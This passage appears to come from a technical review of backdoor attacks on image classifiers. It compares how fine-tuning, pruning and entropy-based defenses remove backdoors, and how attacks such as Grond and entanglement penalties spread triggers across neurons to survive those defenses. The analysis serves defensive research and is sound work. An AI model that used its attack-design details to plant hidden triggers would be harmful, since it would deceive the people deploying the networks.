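| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

If sharing exposes a backdoor to fine-tuning, the success rates in the fine-tuning column should be lower for the pruning-aware attack than for the ordinary one. The traffic-sign results fit this well. Because the success rate there compares accuracy on triggered and clean signs, the figures imply that the fine-tuned network correctly classified about 51% of triggered signs after the pruning-aware attack and only about 7% after the ordinary one.

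The speech network showed the opposite result. Fine-tuning lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate by 33.5 points and the pruning-aware backdoor's by only 26. This doesn't support the claim that sharing neurons exposed the backdoor, but it may not show that sharing protected it either, because the gap isn't large and the paper gives a single figure for each case, with no spread across training runs.

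Results from the face network don't distinguish the two attacks, because fine-tuning removed both backdoors completely. Removal of the ordinary backdoor is still a problem for the argument that fine-tuning should leave such a backdoor's neurons unchanged. Perhaps some clean faces activated those neurons. Fine-tuning may also have changed earlier layers, so that the sunglasses no longer activated the neurons even though their weights stayed the same.

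The fine-pruning results are also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account of the pruning-aware backdoor, in which pruning removes only decoy neurons and the later fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. If so, fine-tuning alone should work about as well as fine-pruning, and they write that it does. This is true of the face network and roughly true of the traffic signs, where attack success was 41.9% after fine-tuning alone and 36.6% after fine-pruning. For speech, however, it was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. Removing decoys, which are silent on all inputs, can't easily explain that difference. Perhaps the pruning also removed some shared neurons. This would have weakened the backdoor directly, and it would also have raised the clean loss, giving fine-tuning larger gradients.

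They also advise an attacker who expects fine-tuning to use the ordinary attack, but in their speech results the pruning-aware attack works better against fine-tuning. They score the defender by clean accuracy minus attack success, and a defender who fine-tunes gets 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one. Their results better support their practical advice to defenders. Fine-pruning matched or beat fine-tuning in every row of the table and never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. On traffic signs, clean accuracy rose.

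### Later tests of the gradient argument

The 2018 reasoning is still in use. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a different way of fine-tuning, says the standard method fails because clean data don't activate the backdoor. But Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, looked at the gradients and found a different pattern. They trained an image classifier with an ordinary backdoor, triggered by a faint second image blended into the whole picture, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Fine-tuning it for 100 passes over a clean set 5% the size of the training data lowered attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

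Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, then compared the size of their gradients at the start of fine-tuning. If the 2018 explanation were right, neurons that respond strongly to the trigger would have gradients near zero and the others would have larger ones. Instead, gradients were very small throughout the layer and did not differ significantly between the top and bottom of the ranking. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network already fits the clean data so well that fine-tuning changes little. They measured only one batch of 256 images in one network, so the 2018 explanation may still hold elsewhere. But the result shows that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even when the trigger neurons have gradients similar to the rest. In that case, moving the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use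 would not make fine-tuning remove it.

Using more clean data may not solve the problem. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports fine-tuning networks with four different backdoors on all the available clean samples. The clean loss fell steadily along the path from the old weights to the new ones, but the backdoor loss stayed low. Fine-tuning minimizes only the clean loss, so it can improve performance on clean inputs without removing the backdoor.

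Liu and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They warned that an attacker might find starting weights close to a minimum of the clean loss that still contains the backdoor, and said they could not rule out such weights. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, since the defender would in effect be training from scratch, but they did not say how much is enough.

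*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes closer to testing shared neurons. The attackers set the network's weights by hand and avoided filters with low activation on clean inputs, so the backdoor used filters that clean inputs also activate. Attack success after fine-pruning was still at least 81%. Compared with backdoors learned from poisoned data, these backdoors survived better on images of house numbers, by 9 to 27 points, but worse on small photographs of objects, by 5 to 17 points, so sharing neurons did not consistently help or hurt. The paper measured attack success after fine-pruning had reduced clean accuracy by 5%. The second step of fine-pruning, fine-tuning, usually restores accuracy, so the fine-tuning in this test may have been light.

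*Temporal Poisoning* attributes its own backdoors to shared neurons and predicts, contrary to the 2018 argument, that fine-tuning after pruning would restore clean accuracy and leave these backdoors in place. The paper does not test this prediction.

### How far the proof reaches

Liu and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, all small by current standards and all with ReLU activations. Coding by activation strength depends partly on ReLU having no upper limit, so a network whose neurons saturate might be less able to use it.

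They also pruned and measured only the last convolutional layer, so the activation maps don't show whether the backdoor had dedicated neurons earlier in the network, such as filters that detect the edge of the sunglasses. Apart from the question of sharing, *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows which layer the defender will prune can keep the backdoor in the others.

The biggest limit is that the attacker must control training. Someone who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset can't remove neurons halfway through training and restore them at the end. In the pruning-aware attack, the network learned the backdoor after the attacker had removed the dormant neurons, so it had to use neurons that clean inputs also activate. This shows that a backdoor doesn't need dormant neurons. It doesn't show which neurons a backdoor will use when dormant ones are available during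 training, and in the same paper's ordinary backdoored networks, the activation maps did show separate neurons for the trigger.

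## Attacks and watermarks trained to overlap with clean features

The pruning-aware attack pushes a backdoor into active neurons by removing dormant ones during training. Most later designs keep all the neurons and add a term to the training objective that favors similar representations of triggered and clean inputs. Many of these designs are attacks, but one of the earliest was meant to protect networks from theft.

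### Backdoors as proof of ownership

In model extraction, a customer who pays for access to a company's network copies it by sending in many inputs, recording the answers and training a new network on them. To help prove the theft, the company can plant a backdoor in the original network as a watermark. If a competitor's network gives the same odd answer to inputs with the trigger, it is probably a copy.

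An ordinary backdoor makes a poor watermark. Someone who steals a model by training a copy on its outputs doesn't use inputs that contain the trigger, so the copy has little reason to learn the response to it. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) link this weakness to the backdoor using different neurons from the clean task. They trained a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and a backdoor triggered by a white square in a corner, then recorded how often each neuron activated. Clean and triggered digits activated different neurons, and triggered digits activated fewer. They conclude that the network had roughly split into two parts, and that a thief copies only the part that handles clean inputs.

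But a worked example in the same paper shows that separate neurons are not the whole reason. A small network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1 in ordinary data, and should answer 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The watermark is that it also answers 1 whenever x₂ is −1. The network answers 1 if this score is positive:

score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

where R is the ReLU function. On ordinary data the score equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should, and when x₂ is −1 it equals x₁, which is positive. The neuron R(x₂ + 2) is active either way, with an output between 2 and 3 on ordinary data and 1 on the watermark. A copy trained on ordinary data learned the score 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1, which is at most −0.04 when x₂ is −1. The watermark was gone, even though ordinary inputs used the neuron that carried it, because ordinary data don't determine what a network should do at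 x₂ = −1. To survive copying, the response to the trigger has to follow from how the network handles clean inputs.

### The soft nearest neighbor loss

Jia and colleagues try to achieve this with the soft nearest neighbor loss, which measures how well two or more groups of points mix:

SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log( Sᵢ / Aᵢ )

Sᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T), summed over the other points j in the same group as i

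Aᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T), summed over all the other points k

Each xᵢ is one layer's output for one input, and N is the number of inputs. The two groups are triggered inputs and clean inputs that have the target label. The exponential turns the squared distance between two points into a closeness score, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The temperature T sets how fast the score falls. When T is low, only the nearest neighbors count. Sᵢ is the sum of a point's closeness scores with its own group, and Aᵢ is the sum of its scores with all points. When all of a point's near neighbors come from its own group, Sᵢ/Aᵢ is near 1, so its logarithm and the loss are close to 0. The loss rises as the groups mix.

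Suppose a layer has a single neuron and T is 1. If two clean inputs produce outputs of 0 and 1, and two triggered inputs produce 10 and 11, the loss is almost exactly 0. If the triggered inputs also produce 0 and 1, only 21% of each point's closeness to the other points comes from its own group, and the loss rises to 1.55.

To make the groups mix, Jia and colleagues subtract this quantity from the usual loss:

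total loss = cross-entropy − κ · Σ SNNL, summed over layers

The weight κ controls the trade-off between the two aims. Lowering the total loss raises the soft nearest neighbor loss, which pulls triggered inputs towards clean inputs of the target class. This term applies only to batches that combine these two groups, and other batches use cross-entropy alone. Each layer has its own temperature, which is adjusted during training. When Jia and colleagues raised κ far enough, watermark success approached 100%, but clean accuracy fell significantly.

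The formula uses distances between whole layer outputs, not single neurons. It still discourages dedicated trigger neurons, because a neuron that fires strongly on triggered inputs and never on clean ones increases the distance between the two groups. But it only slightly penalizes a dedicated neuron that fires weakly and has a large outgoing weight.

### Watermarks in copied networks

With the new loss, clean and triggered digits activated the 32 hidden neurons in more similar patterns. In a larger convolutional network, the patterns became more alike in deeper layers. This is evidence of sharing as measured by activation. However, the plots show only how often each neuron is on, not how strongly it fires or how much the watermark depends on it.

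The copies are more informative. For each type of data, Jia and colleagues trained one network with an ordinary watermark and one with an entangled watermark, then extracted a copy of each. Watermark success here is the share of triggered inputs that get the owner's label, minus the same share in a network without the watermark.

| Data | Network | Ordinary watermark: success in the copy | Entangled watermark: success in the copy |
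|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Convolutional | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | Recurrent | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Residual | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Residual | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Residual | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The thief trains each copy from random weights on clean inputs only. Neurons that these inputs don't activate get no gradient, so this training can't build a neuron that responds only to the trigger. The copy of the digit classifier still responds to the trigger about two thirds of the time, almost certainly through neurons that clean digits activated during training.

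Pruning the copies gave results consistent with this. Jia and colleagues removed the neurons that clean inputs activated least often, and watermark success dropped below 20% only when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points. Fine-pruning removed the watermark more effectively, but watermark success stayed around 20% up to the point where further pruning would have damaged the copy. That test somewhat favored the watermark, because the watermarked network had labeled the fine-tuning data. Neither test has a good control, because ordinary watermarks had mostly disappeared from the copies before any pruning.

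Another experiment tested whether the overlap helps the watermark survive. A thief who knows the trigger can reverse the sign of κ, so that training the copy pushes the two groups apart. On the clothing images, this cut watermark success from 48.8% to 6.3% if the thief correctly guessed which class the owner had added the trigger to and which label the owner wanted it to produce. With a wrong guess, success fell only to 22.8%. The overlap therefore seems to help the watermark survive, though this experiment also acts on whole layers rather than single neurons.

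Watermarked inputs were still far from fully mixed with clean ones. Two standard anomaly detectors, applied to the last hidden layer's activations on the clothing images, flagged 99.9% and 92.8% of the watermarked inputs as unusual. They also flagged enough clean images that a thief who used them would lose 7.0 or 8.6 points of accuracy, respectively.

The three residual networks in the table did worst. A residual network has connections that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so information can bypass those layers. Jia and colleagues suggest that a triggered image and a clean image of the target class share almost no features, and that these connections make the difference harder to remove. For residual networks, they used watermark images from a different dataset because forcing those images to overlap with the target class reduced accuracy less. Much of the later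 work on backdoors uses residual networks, so the strong results on small convolutional networks may not apply to it.

### Attacks that penalize distance

Attackers who control training can use the same idea to hide a backdoor. An early example is Tan and Shokri's *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, followed in 2021 by Doan, Lao and Li's *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*. Both attacks add a term to the training loss that reduces the difference between the representations of triggered and clean inputs. They are designed mainly to defeat defenses that look for a separate cluster of triggered inputs, so success against those defenses doesn't show which neurons the backdoor uses.

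Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, come closer to answering that question, because they tested pruning with and without the penalty. Their entanglement regularizer is a squared distance:

penalty = ‖f_triggered − f_target‖²

Here f_triggered is the representation of a triggered image and f_target is the average representation of clean images from the target class. The training loss is a weighted sum of this penalty, the classification loss and a term that keeps the trigger faint. The penalty pulls the representation of every triggered image towards f_target, whereas the soft nearest neighbor loss compares individual clean and triggered inputs with each other.

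The squared distance is a sum over neurons, which shows why penalizing it should help the backdoor survive pruning. If a neuron is 0 on all clean images of the target class and the trigger raises it to a, that neuron adds a² to the penalty, so training directly reduces the trigger's use of it. Neurons that already fire for the target class add nothing to the penalty as long as the trigger brings them to their usual level.

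Zhong and colleagues ran the comparison on a residual network that sorted faces into eight classes. Without the penalty, removing 504 neurons cut attack success to 23.5% and lost only about 3% of clean accuracy. The last convolutional layer of this architecture has 512 channels, so the clean task needed very few of them and the backdoor had relied on others. With the penalty, pruning couldn't weaken the backdoor without also lowering clean accuracy.

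This is good evidence that a penalty on representations can change which neurons carry a backdoor, since the attack was otherwise the same. The evidence is limited to one dataset and to pruning near the output, which is presumably also where the penalty acts. An earlier layer could still contain a dedicated trigger detector, such as a neuron that is silent on clean images, switches on when it sees the trigger, and has outgoing weights that then produce exactly the pattern that clean images of the target class produce. Triggered and clean images would then have fully overlapping representations in the later layer, but a defender could remove the backdoor by deleting that one neuron, without reducing accuracy on clean images. The soft nearest neighbor loss makes this harder when it covers every layer.

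### Mixing through the poisoned data alone

An attacker who can only add training examples has no access to the loss, but Qi and colleagues found a way for such an attacker to reduce the separation between clusters. They add the trigger to a set of images, give some of them the target label, and leave the correct labels on the rest. The network then can't fit the data by assigning the target label whenever the trigger appears. Qi and colleagues expect it to combine the trigger with other image features instead, which would make the backdoor depend more on features from the clean task.

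The correctly labeled images also weaken the attack. To compensate, Qi and colleagues used weaker and more varied versions of the trigger in training and the full trigger at test time. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, 150 triggered images had the wrong label and another 150 or 300 had the right one.

Qi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group and is lower when the groups are less separated. For a trigger that blends a second image into the whole picture, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.11. A defense that searches training data for poisoned clusters caught 96.4% of the mislabeled images from the ordinary attack and 6.9% from the new one. But the two distributions still differed when the researchers knew which samples contained the trigger and fitted a linear boundary between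 the groups. The clusters also became easier to detect when the number of mislabeled images rose to 1,000.

If separate clusters were a sign of separate neurons, reducing the separation should make pruning much less effective. Fine-pruning lowered the ordinary blended backdoor's attack success from 89.0% to 78.1%, while the new, mixed backdoor went from 76.5% to 77.5%. This difference may be a small advantage for mixing. But both backdoors remained effective even though fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 81% and 77%, respectively, so strong separation evidently did not make the ordinary one easy to prune.

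### Prominent neurons behind mixed representations

Xu and colleagues raise the main objection to treating mixed representations as shared neurons. They studied 12 attacks, including several designed to hide in representation space, and computed the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons near the output of a residual network. Some neurons in the backdoored networks had much larger values than neurons in clean networks. They argue that a backdoor with hidden representations can still rely on a few prominent neurons, which a defender can find and remove.

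But a prominent neuron can also help classify clean inputs. An attack that mixes triggered inputs perfectly with the target class has to change some activations a lot. In the three-neuron toy network, clean T inputs sit at (h, g, d) = (0, 3, 0). If the trigger moved A and C inputs to that point, g would rise from 0 to 3 on all of them, the largest trigger-activated change in the layer. Because g also detects class T, removing it would both end the attack and reduce clean accuracy to 67%.

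The objection therefore depends on removing the prominent neurons, and Xu and colleagues report that doing so disabled ten of the attacks while clean accuracy stayed high. One attack in their comparison, SSDT, is especially relevant because it adds terms to the training loss to obscure the difference between clean and triggered inputs. Pruning by Zheng and colleagues' Lipschitz bound, without further training, cut its success rate from 90.3% to 1.2% and barely changed clean accuracy. Mixing representations evidently did not make this backdoor depend on neurons the clean task needs.

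The objection doesn't refute every design that trains for overlap. The 12 attacks include one by Qi and colleagues but not the entangled watermarks, the entanglement regularizer, or the attacks by Tan and Shokri and by Doan, Lao and Li. The pruning results for the entangled watermarks and the regularizer suggest that some training objectives move a backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use. Xu and colleagues show only that this can't be inferred from the representations alone.

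### Grond and the suppression of prominent neurons

Xu and colleagues then built Grond, an attack meant to leave no prominent neurons. The attacker trains the network and supplies it to the user. The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker calculates using a separate network trained on clean data. The pattern pushes images of any class towards the target class, so it contains features that networks already associate with that class. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images of the target class without changing their labels.

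The second part of the attack runs a pruning defense during training. After each pass through the training data, the attacker calculates every channel's Lipschitz bound. If a channel's bound is far above its layer's average, the attacker replaces the channel's weights with the layer's mean weights, then continues training. Setting the weights to zero instead prevented training from converging. The network can relearn the backdoor in the next pass, but the attacker will again overwrite any channel that becomes too sensitive. According to Xu and colleagues, repeating this spreads the backdoor over many neurons, none of which stands out.

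The calculation uses only the weights, not the trigger. It therefore also suppresses channels that respond strongly to clean features, and it isn't designed to move the backdoor into neurons that the clean task needs.

Xu and colleagues tested four pruning defenses on a residual network, ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Defense | How it finds neurons to remove | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
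|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Fine-pruning | Low activation on clean inputs | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Sensitivity to harmful noise in the weights | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Lipschitz pruning | A high bound on the channel's sensitivity | 93.3% | 87.9% |
| Pruning after unlearning and recovery | How the neuron behaves when the network forgets and relearns clean data | 91.8% | 85.2% |

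Grond's attack success rate averaged 91.7% after the four defenses. The failure of the Lipschitz-based defense is the least surprising, because Grond's training suppresses the quantity this defense uses to find suspicious channels. The other defenses use different criteria, so their failure is better evidence that the backdoor was not concentrated in a part of the network that is easy to remove.

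To check whether the suppression step was responsible, Xu and colleagues trained networks with the same trigger but without that step. Before any defense, attack success on InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional architecture, was about 97% with or without the step. After they applied FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method by Zhu and colleagues that reduces unusually large weights, attack success fell to 2.4% without the suppression step but only to 92.0% with it.

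The effect is large, but it concerns fine-tuning rather than pruning. On the same architecture, attack success after Lipschitz pruning was 96.6% even without the suppression step, so the step made no real difference there. FT-SAM targets large weights and Grond prevents them from forming, so the result may show only that the attack removed the weights this defense acts on.

Other experiments suggest that the suppression step can also help attacks survive pruning. Xu and colleagues tried replacing it with extra poisoned images in the other classes, without directly editing the weights. The best version reached 90.8% attack success, but Lipschitz pruning reduced this to 5.8%. When they added the suppression step to existing attacks and tested them against adversarial neuron pruning, it helped several, including the *BadNets* attack with its fixed patch, but made little difference to three attacks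 that change the image more subtly. Xu and colleagues suspect that such slight changes need prominent neurons to have any effect.

### Sharing or dispersion

In the hardest test of the backdoor attack Grond, Xu and colleagues used the trigger itself to rank neurons in the layer before the class scores by how much it changed their activation (trigger-activated change). Removing the highest-ranked neurons reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The researchers conclude that the backdoor neurons are hard to separate from clean ones without harming clean performance, and that the backdoor has spread to more neurons.

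These conclusions are different, because a backdoor could be dispersed without any neuron being important to both behaviors. In the earlier example of a trigger that raises each of 512 channels by 0.1, ranking the channels by trigger-activated change would put them in an almost arbitrary order. Pruning 100 of them would weaken the trigger's effect by only about 20%, but it would also remove a fifth of the channels available for clean inputs, so clean accuracy could easily fall. Even if clean inputs also activated these channels, Li and colleagues' method would not classify any of them as a hybrid filter, because each contributes so little to the backdoor.

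Grond's trigger gives some reason to expect more than this, because it contains features of the target class. That class was birds in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so neurons that help recognize birds probably respond to the trigger. Removing them would then damage both the backdoor and the recognition of birds. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that could no longer recognize birds at all would lose up to ten points of clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues report only the fall in overall clean accuracy, but measuring it for each class would help distinguish the explanations. A loss concentrated in birds would point to neurons shared with the target class, while a loss spread over all ten classes would fit dispersion better.

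The experiment with the *BadNets* patch is evidence that dispersion explains at least part of the resistance to pruning. A fixed patch contains no features of the target class, but the suppression step still made that backdoor harder to prune. Resistance can therefore increase even when the trigger does not resemble clean features.

Xu and colleagues also added random noise to the weights and biases of Grond's normalization layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, while attack success rose from 98.0% to 99.7%. A general drift towards the target label can't explain this, because the network still classified most clean images correctly. If the backdoor relied on the same neurons as the clean task in the same way, the noise should have weakened both. A trigger that sends many small signals in the same direction would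 be less vulnerable, since random disturbances to them would partly cancel out. The result would also make sense if the trigger and clean features shared neurons but the trigger produced a much stronger signal.

Deciding between these possibilities would require measuring how clean and backdoor loss change when individual neurons, and groups of them, are deleted. If small groups were important to both behaviors, a defender who deleted them would lose some clean accuracy. If the backdoor were only dispersed across many neurons, the defender might still remove it with little loss of clean accuracy by finding the direction in which the trigger shifts the whole layer's activations and cancelling that shift.

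## Measurements in ordinarily poisoned image networks

Attackers who control training can make a backdoor share neurons with clean features. Researchers have examined backdoored networks with known triggers to find out whether this also happens when attackers only poison the data and training is otherwise ordinary. The two most direct studies seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found hybrid filters, while Xu and colleagues could remove the neurons that responded most to the trigger with little loss of clean accuracy.

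### Hybrid filters

Li and colleagues studied residual networks (ResNet18) with six backdoors. Two of the triggers were patches, and a third was a pattern blended into the whole image. Of the other three attacks, one kept the correct labels on the poisoned images, another used a trigger that differed from image to image, and the last used a slight warping of the image as the trigger. They measured the clean loss change and the backdoor loss change of filters in shallow and deep layers. Some filters had positive values for both, which makes them hybrid.

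The paper does not report how many filters were hybrid or what share of a layer they made up. Its plots divide the filters at zero, so a filter appears to contribute to both behaviors even if removing it raises each loss only slightly. The definition of a hybrid filter allows for higher thresholds, but the paper gives no values for them. A large network has many filters that do almost nothing. If removing such a filter moved each loss up or down at random, about a quarter of these filters would fall in the hybrid part of the plot. A filter's distance from zero on both measures is therefore much better evidence that it contributes to both behaviors than its position in that part of the plot.

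Li and colleagues say that hybrid filters may occur in the first convolutional layer, for example, and they name no other layer. Sharing is almost inevitable there. The first layer of a ResNet18 has 64 filters, and all the information that later layers receive about an image, including its trigger, has to pass through them. A filter that detects bright edges will respond to the edge of a white square as well as to the edge of a wing. The dormant-neuron premise can still hold despite this sharing, because the pruning defense of 2018 removed neurons only from the last convolutional layer. Hybrid filters in deep layers would be a bigger problem for the premise. Li and colleagues also plotted deep layers, but they do not compare the number of hybrid filters at the two depths.

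The hybrid filters are evidence that backdoor and clean behavior causally depend on some of the same filters. Each one is an exception to the premise's second claim, that a network can lose its trigger neurons without losing much clean accuracy. How much these exceptions matter depends on how much removing the filters raises the clean loss and on whether a defender needs to remove them at all.

### Removing the neurons most sensitive to the trigger

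Xu and colleagues tested groups of neurons instead of single ones. They calculated the trigger-activated change of each neuron in ResNet18 networks, then set a neuron's weights to zero if its change exceeded a threshold. A high threshold removes only the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, and a lower one removes more. They tried a range of thresholds on ten attacks, and for every attack at least one threshold gave both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy.

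At least two of the ten attacks must go beyond ordinary poisoning, because only eight of the 12 earlier attacks that the paper compares with Grond are ordinary. The other four are Qi and colleagues' attack, SSDT, one that steers training away from simple trigger features, and one that writes the backdoor directly into the weights. If anything, their inclusion makes the result more striking, since some of them were designed to be hard to find.

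The experiment uses the trigger to calculate the ranking and the attack success rate to choose the best threshold, and no defender has either. The result therefore shows that a suitable set of neurons exists, but not that anyone could find it in practice. The premise requires only that the set exists. The second claim holds for these networks because they kept most of their clean accuracy without the selected neurons, and the third holds because removing those neurons was enough to disable the backdoor.

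Trigger-activated change doesn't measure clean activity, so it can't directly test the first claim, that trigger neurons are quiet on clean inputs. But the same paper contains some indirect evidence. Fine-pruning left six of the 12 attacks with success rates above 90%. Only two of the 12 are missing from the threshold experiment, so at least four of those six were among the attacks that Xu and colleagues disabled by using the trigger to choose neurons. In these cases a removable set of neurons existed, but pruning by clean activation didn't remove enough of it. The simplest explanation is that some of the trigger neurons were fairly active on clean inputs, though fine-pruning may also have stopped before it had removed all the quiet neurons.

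### How both results can hold

A backdoor can involve many neurons but depend on only a few. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and on a clean image each adds 0.02 to the correct class's lead over the attacker's target class, for a total lead of 10.24. The trigger raises the target's score by 4 through each of four prominent neurons and by 0.03 through each of 200 others, for a total of 22. The target class then wins by 11.76.

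Removing one of the 200 minor neurons reduces the clean lead to 10.22 and the target's winning margin on triggered images to 11.75. Both losses rise, so the neuron counts as hybrid if the thresholds are zero, although the backdoor loss rises by less than one ten-millionth (assuming no other class is close). The four prominent neurons are also hybrid by this test, which brings the total to 204, or 40% of the layer.

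Removing only the four prominent neurons lowers the clean lead from 10.24 to 10.16, which would hardly affect accuracy. The trigger then adds only 6 to the target's score, so the attack fails. Removing the 200 minor neurons instead lowers the clean lead to 6.24, but the trigger still adds 16, so the attack succeeds. Hybrid neurons can therefore be common in a network whose backdoor is easy to remove.

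The results of Li and colleagues' own defense fit this picture. It removes filters that have large weights but matter little to the clean task, and deliberately spares hybrid filters that the clean task needs. They set it to remove 30 of the several thousand filters in each network, without any further training. In networks with the same six types of backdoor as in their plots, this reduced attack success to between 0.5% and 3.6%, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Any hybrid filters that remained were therefore not enough to keep the backdoor working.

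The defense did less well against two attacks that plant the backdoor in more elaborate ways. Removing 30 filters left one attack with a 20.4% success rate. The other kept a 9.7% success rate, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the filters carrying these backdoors may have smaller weights, which makes them hard to tell apart from filters that do nothing. The defense may therefore have removed the wrong filters, so these results aren't clear evidence that the backdoor and the clean task need the same filters.

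The difference in layers may also explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues examined both shallow and deep layers, whereas Xu and colleagues focused on 512 neurons near the output. A trigger and a clean feature could share edge detectors early in the network and still activate mostly different neurons by the end. In that case, a defender could leave the shared early filters alone and disable the backdoor in later layers.

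### Two-peaked distributions

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* examines the distribution of each neuron's responses, which gives more detail than an average. A pre-activation is a neuron's value before it passes through ReLU. For a convolutional channel, Zheng's group takes the largest value on the channel's map, which registers a small sticker that an average over the map would dilute. They ran 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images through a poisoned ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two sets of images produced nearly the same distribution in a typical clean neuron but widely separated distributions in a typical backdoor neuron, where the combined distribution had two peaks.

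They model the pre-activation of each neuron, over the whole poisoned training set, as a mixture of two bell curves:

(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ′, σ′²)

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and μ′ and σ′² are the same quantities on triggered images. The paper assumes, based on observation, that μ and μ′ are far apart in backdoor neurons and almost equal in all the others. Real neurons may not fall neatly into these two groups.

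The measurements show that some neurons respond strongly and consistently to the trigger, which the first claim requires, but they don't establish that these neurons are dormant on clean images. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is about −2 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the neuron is dormant until the trigger appears. Another neuron might have values of about 2 and 7. Clean images activate this one, and the trigger only increases its activation, as with the neuron h in the toy network. Both neurons have two peaks the same distance apart, so that distance can't distinguish between them.

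To find these neurons, Zheng's group uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Among all distributions with a given variance, a single bell curve has the highest entropy. The group rescales each neuron's distribution to a variance of 1, so a neuron with one bell-shaped peak has an entropy of about 1.42. If 10% of the images carry the trigger and the two peaks lie ten standard deviations apart, the entropy falls to about 0.59. A neuron whose peaks are close together stays near 1.42 and is hard to detect.

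Calculating the entropy requires the poisoned training set, but not a list of which images carry the trigger. Zheng's group removed every neuron whose entropy was more than three standard deviations below its layer's average, which tests the neurons' causal role instead of only measuring their activation. The table compares the results with those of removing 30 filters, for the five attack types that appear in both papers. All the networks are ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%.

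| Trigger | Li and colleagues: clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success left | Zheng's group: clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.0 | 0.9% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 0.4 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| Trigger on correctly labeled images | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.7 | 0.9% |
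| Slight warping of the image | 0.4 | 3.6% | 0.3 | 2.8% |

Before pruning, all these attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Two groups that chose neurons in quite different ways therefore both found that pruning removes nearly the whole backdoor with a small loss of clean accuracy. This is good support for the second and third claims on CIFAR-10.

The separation was less clear on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Pruning by entropy removed most of the backdoors there, but clean accuracy fell by about 2 points for three of the seven attacks. One of them, which imitates a reflection on the photograph, still succeeded 17.1% of the time. Zheng's group had found this attack's trigger neurons harder to identify on CIFAR-10 as well, and they suggest that its clean and triggered distributions are closer together. If so, its neurons fall between the categories of backdoor neuron and clean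 neuron.

The paper also defines a backdoor neuron causally, using the same backdoor sensitivity as Nguyen and colleagues. Low entropy correlates strongly with this sensitivity, but it also flags some neurons that have little effect on the backdoor. Removing those may account for part of the lost clean accuracy, so removing only the neurons the backdoor depends on could reduce clean accuracy less than the table suggests.

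A second method in the same paper needs no poisoned images. ResNet18's normalization layers store the mean and variance of each channel's values during training. If a tenth of the training images carried the trigger, these stored figures come from the mixture of clean and triggered images, and a defender can compare them with figures calculated from clean images alone. In the example with peaks ten standard deviations apart, the stored mean would be off by one standard deviation and the stored variance would be ten times too large. Such differences are easy to spot, and ten clean images were enough to remove three of the backdoors. A neuron that the trigger barely affects would not show these differences, whether or not the network uses it for clean inputs.

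### Gradients of clean and triggered inputs

Another way to look for overlap is to test whether learning the clean task disturbs the backdoor. If both depended on the same weights in the same way, a change that helps one would usually affect the other. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied this by comparing gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to all the weights is a vector with one component per weight.

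Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that networks learn backdoors much faster than the clean task. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger reached an attack success rate of 100% within ten passes through the data, when its clean accuracy was only 71%. They therefore treat training as two stages, in which the network first learns the backdoor and then gradually learns the clean task. For small changes in the weights,

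f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ − θ_b)

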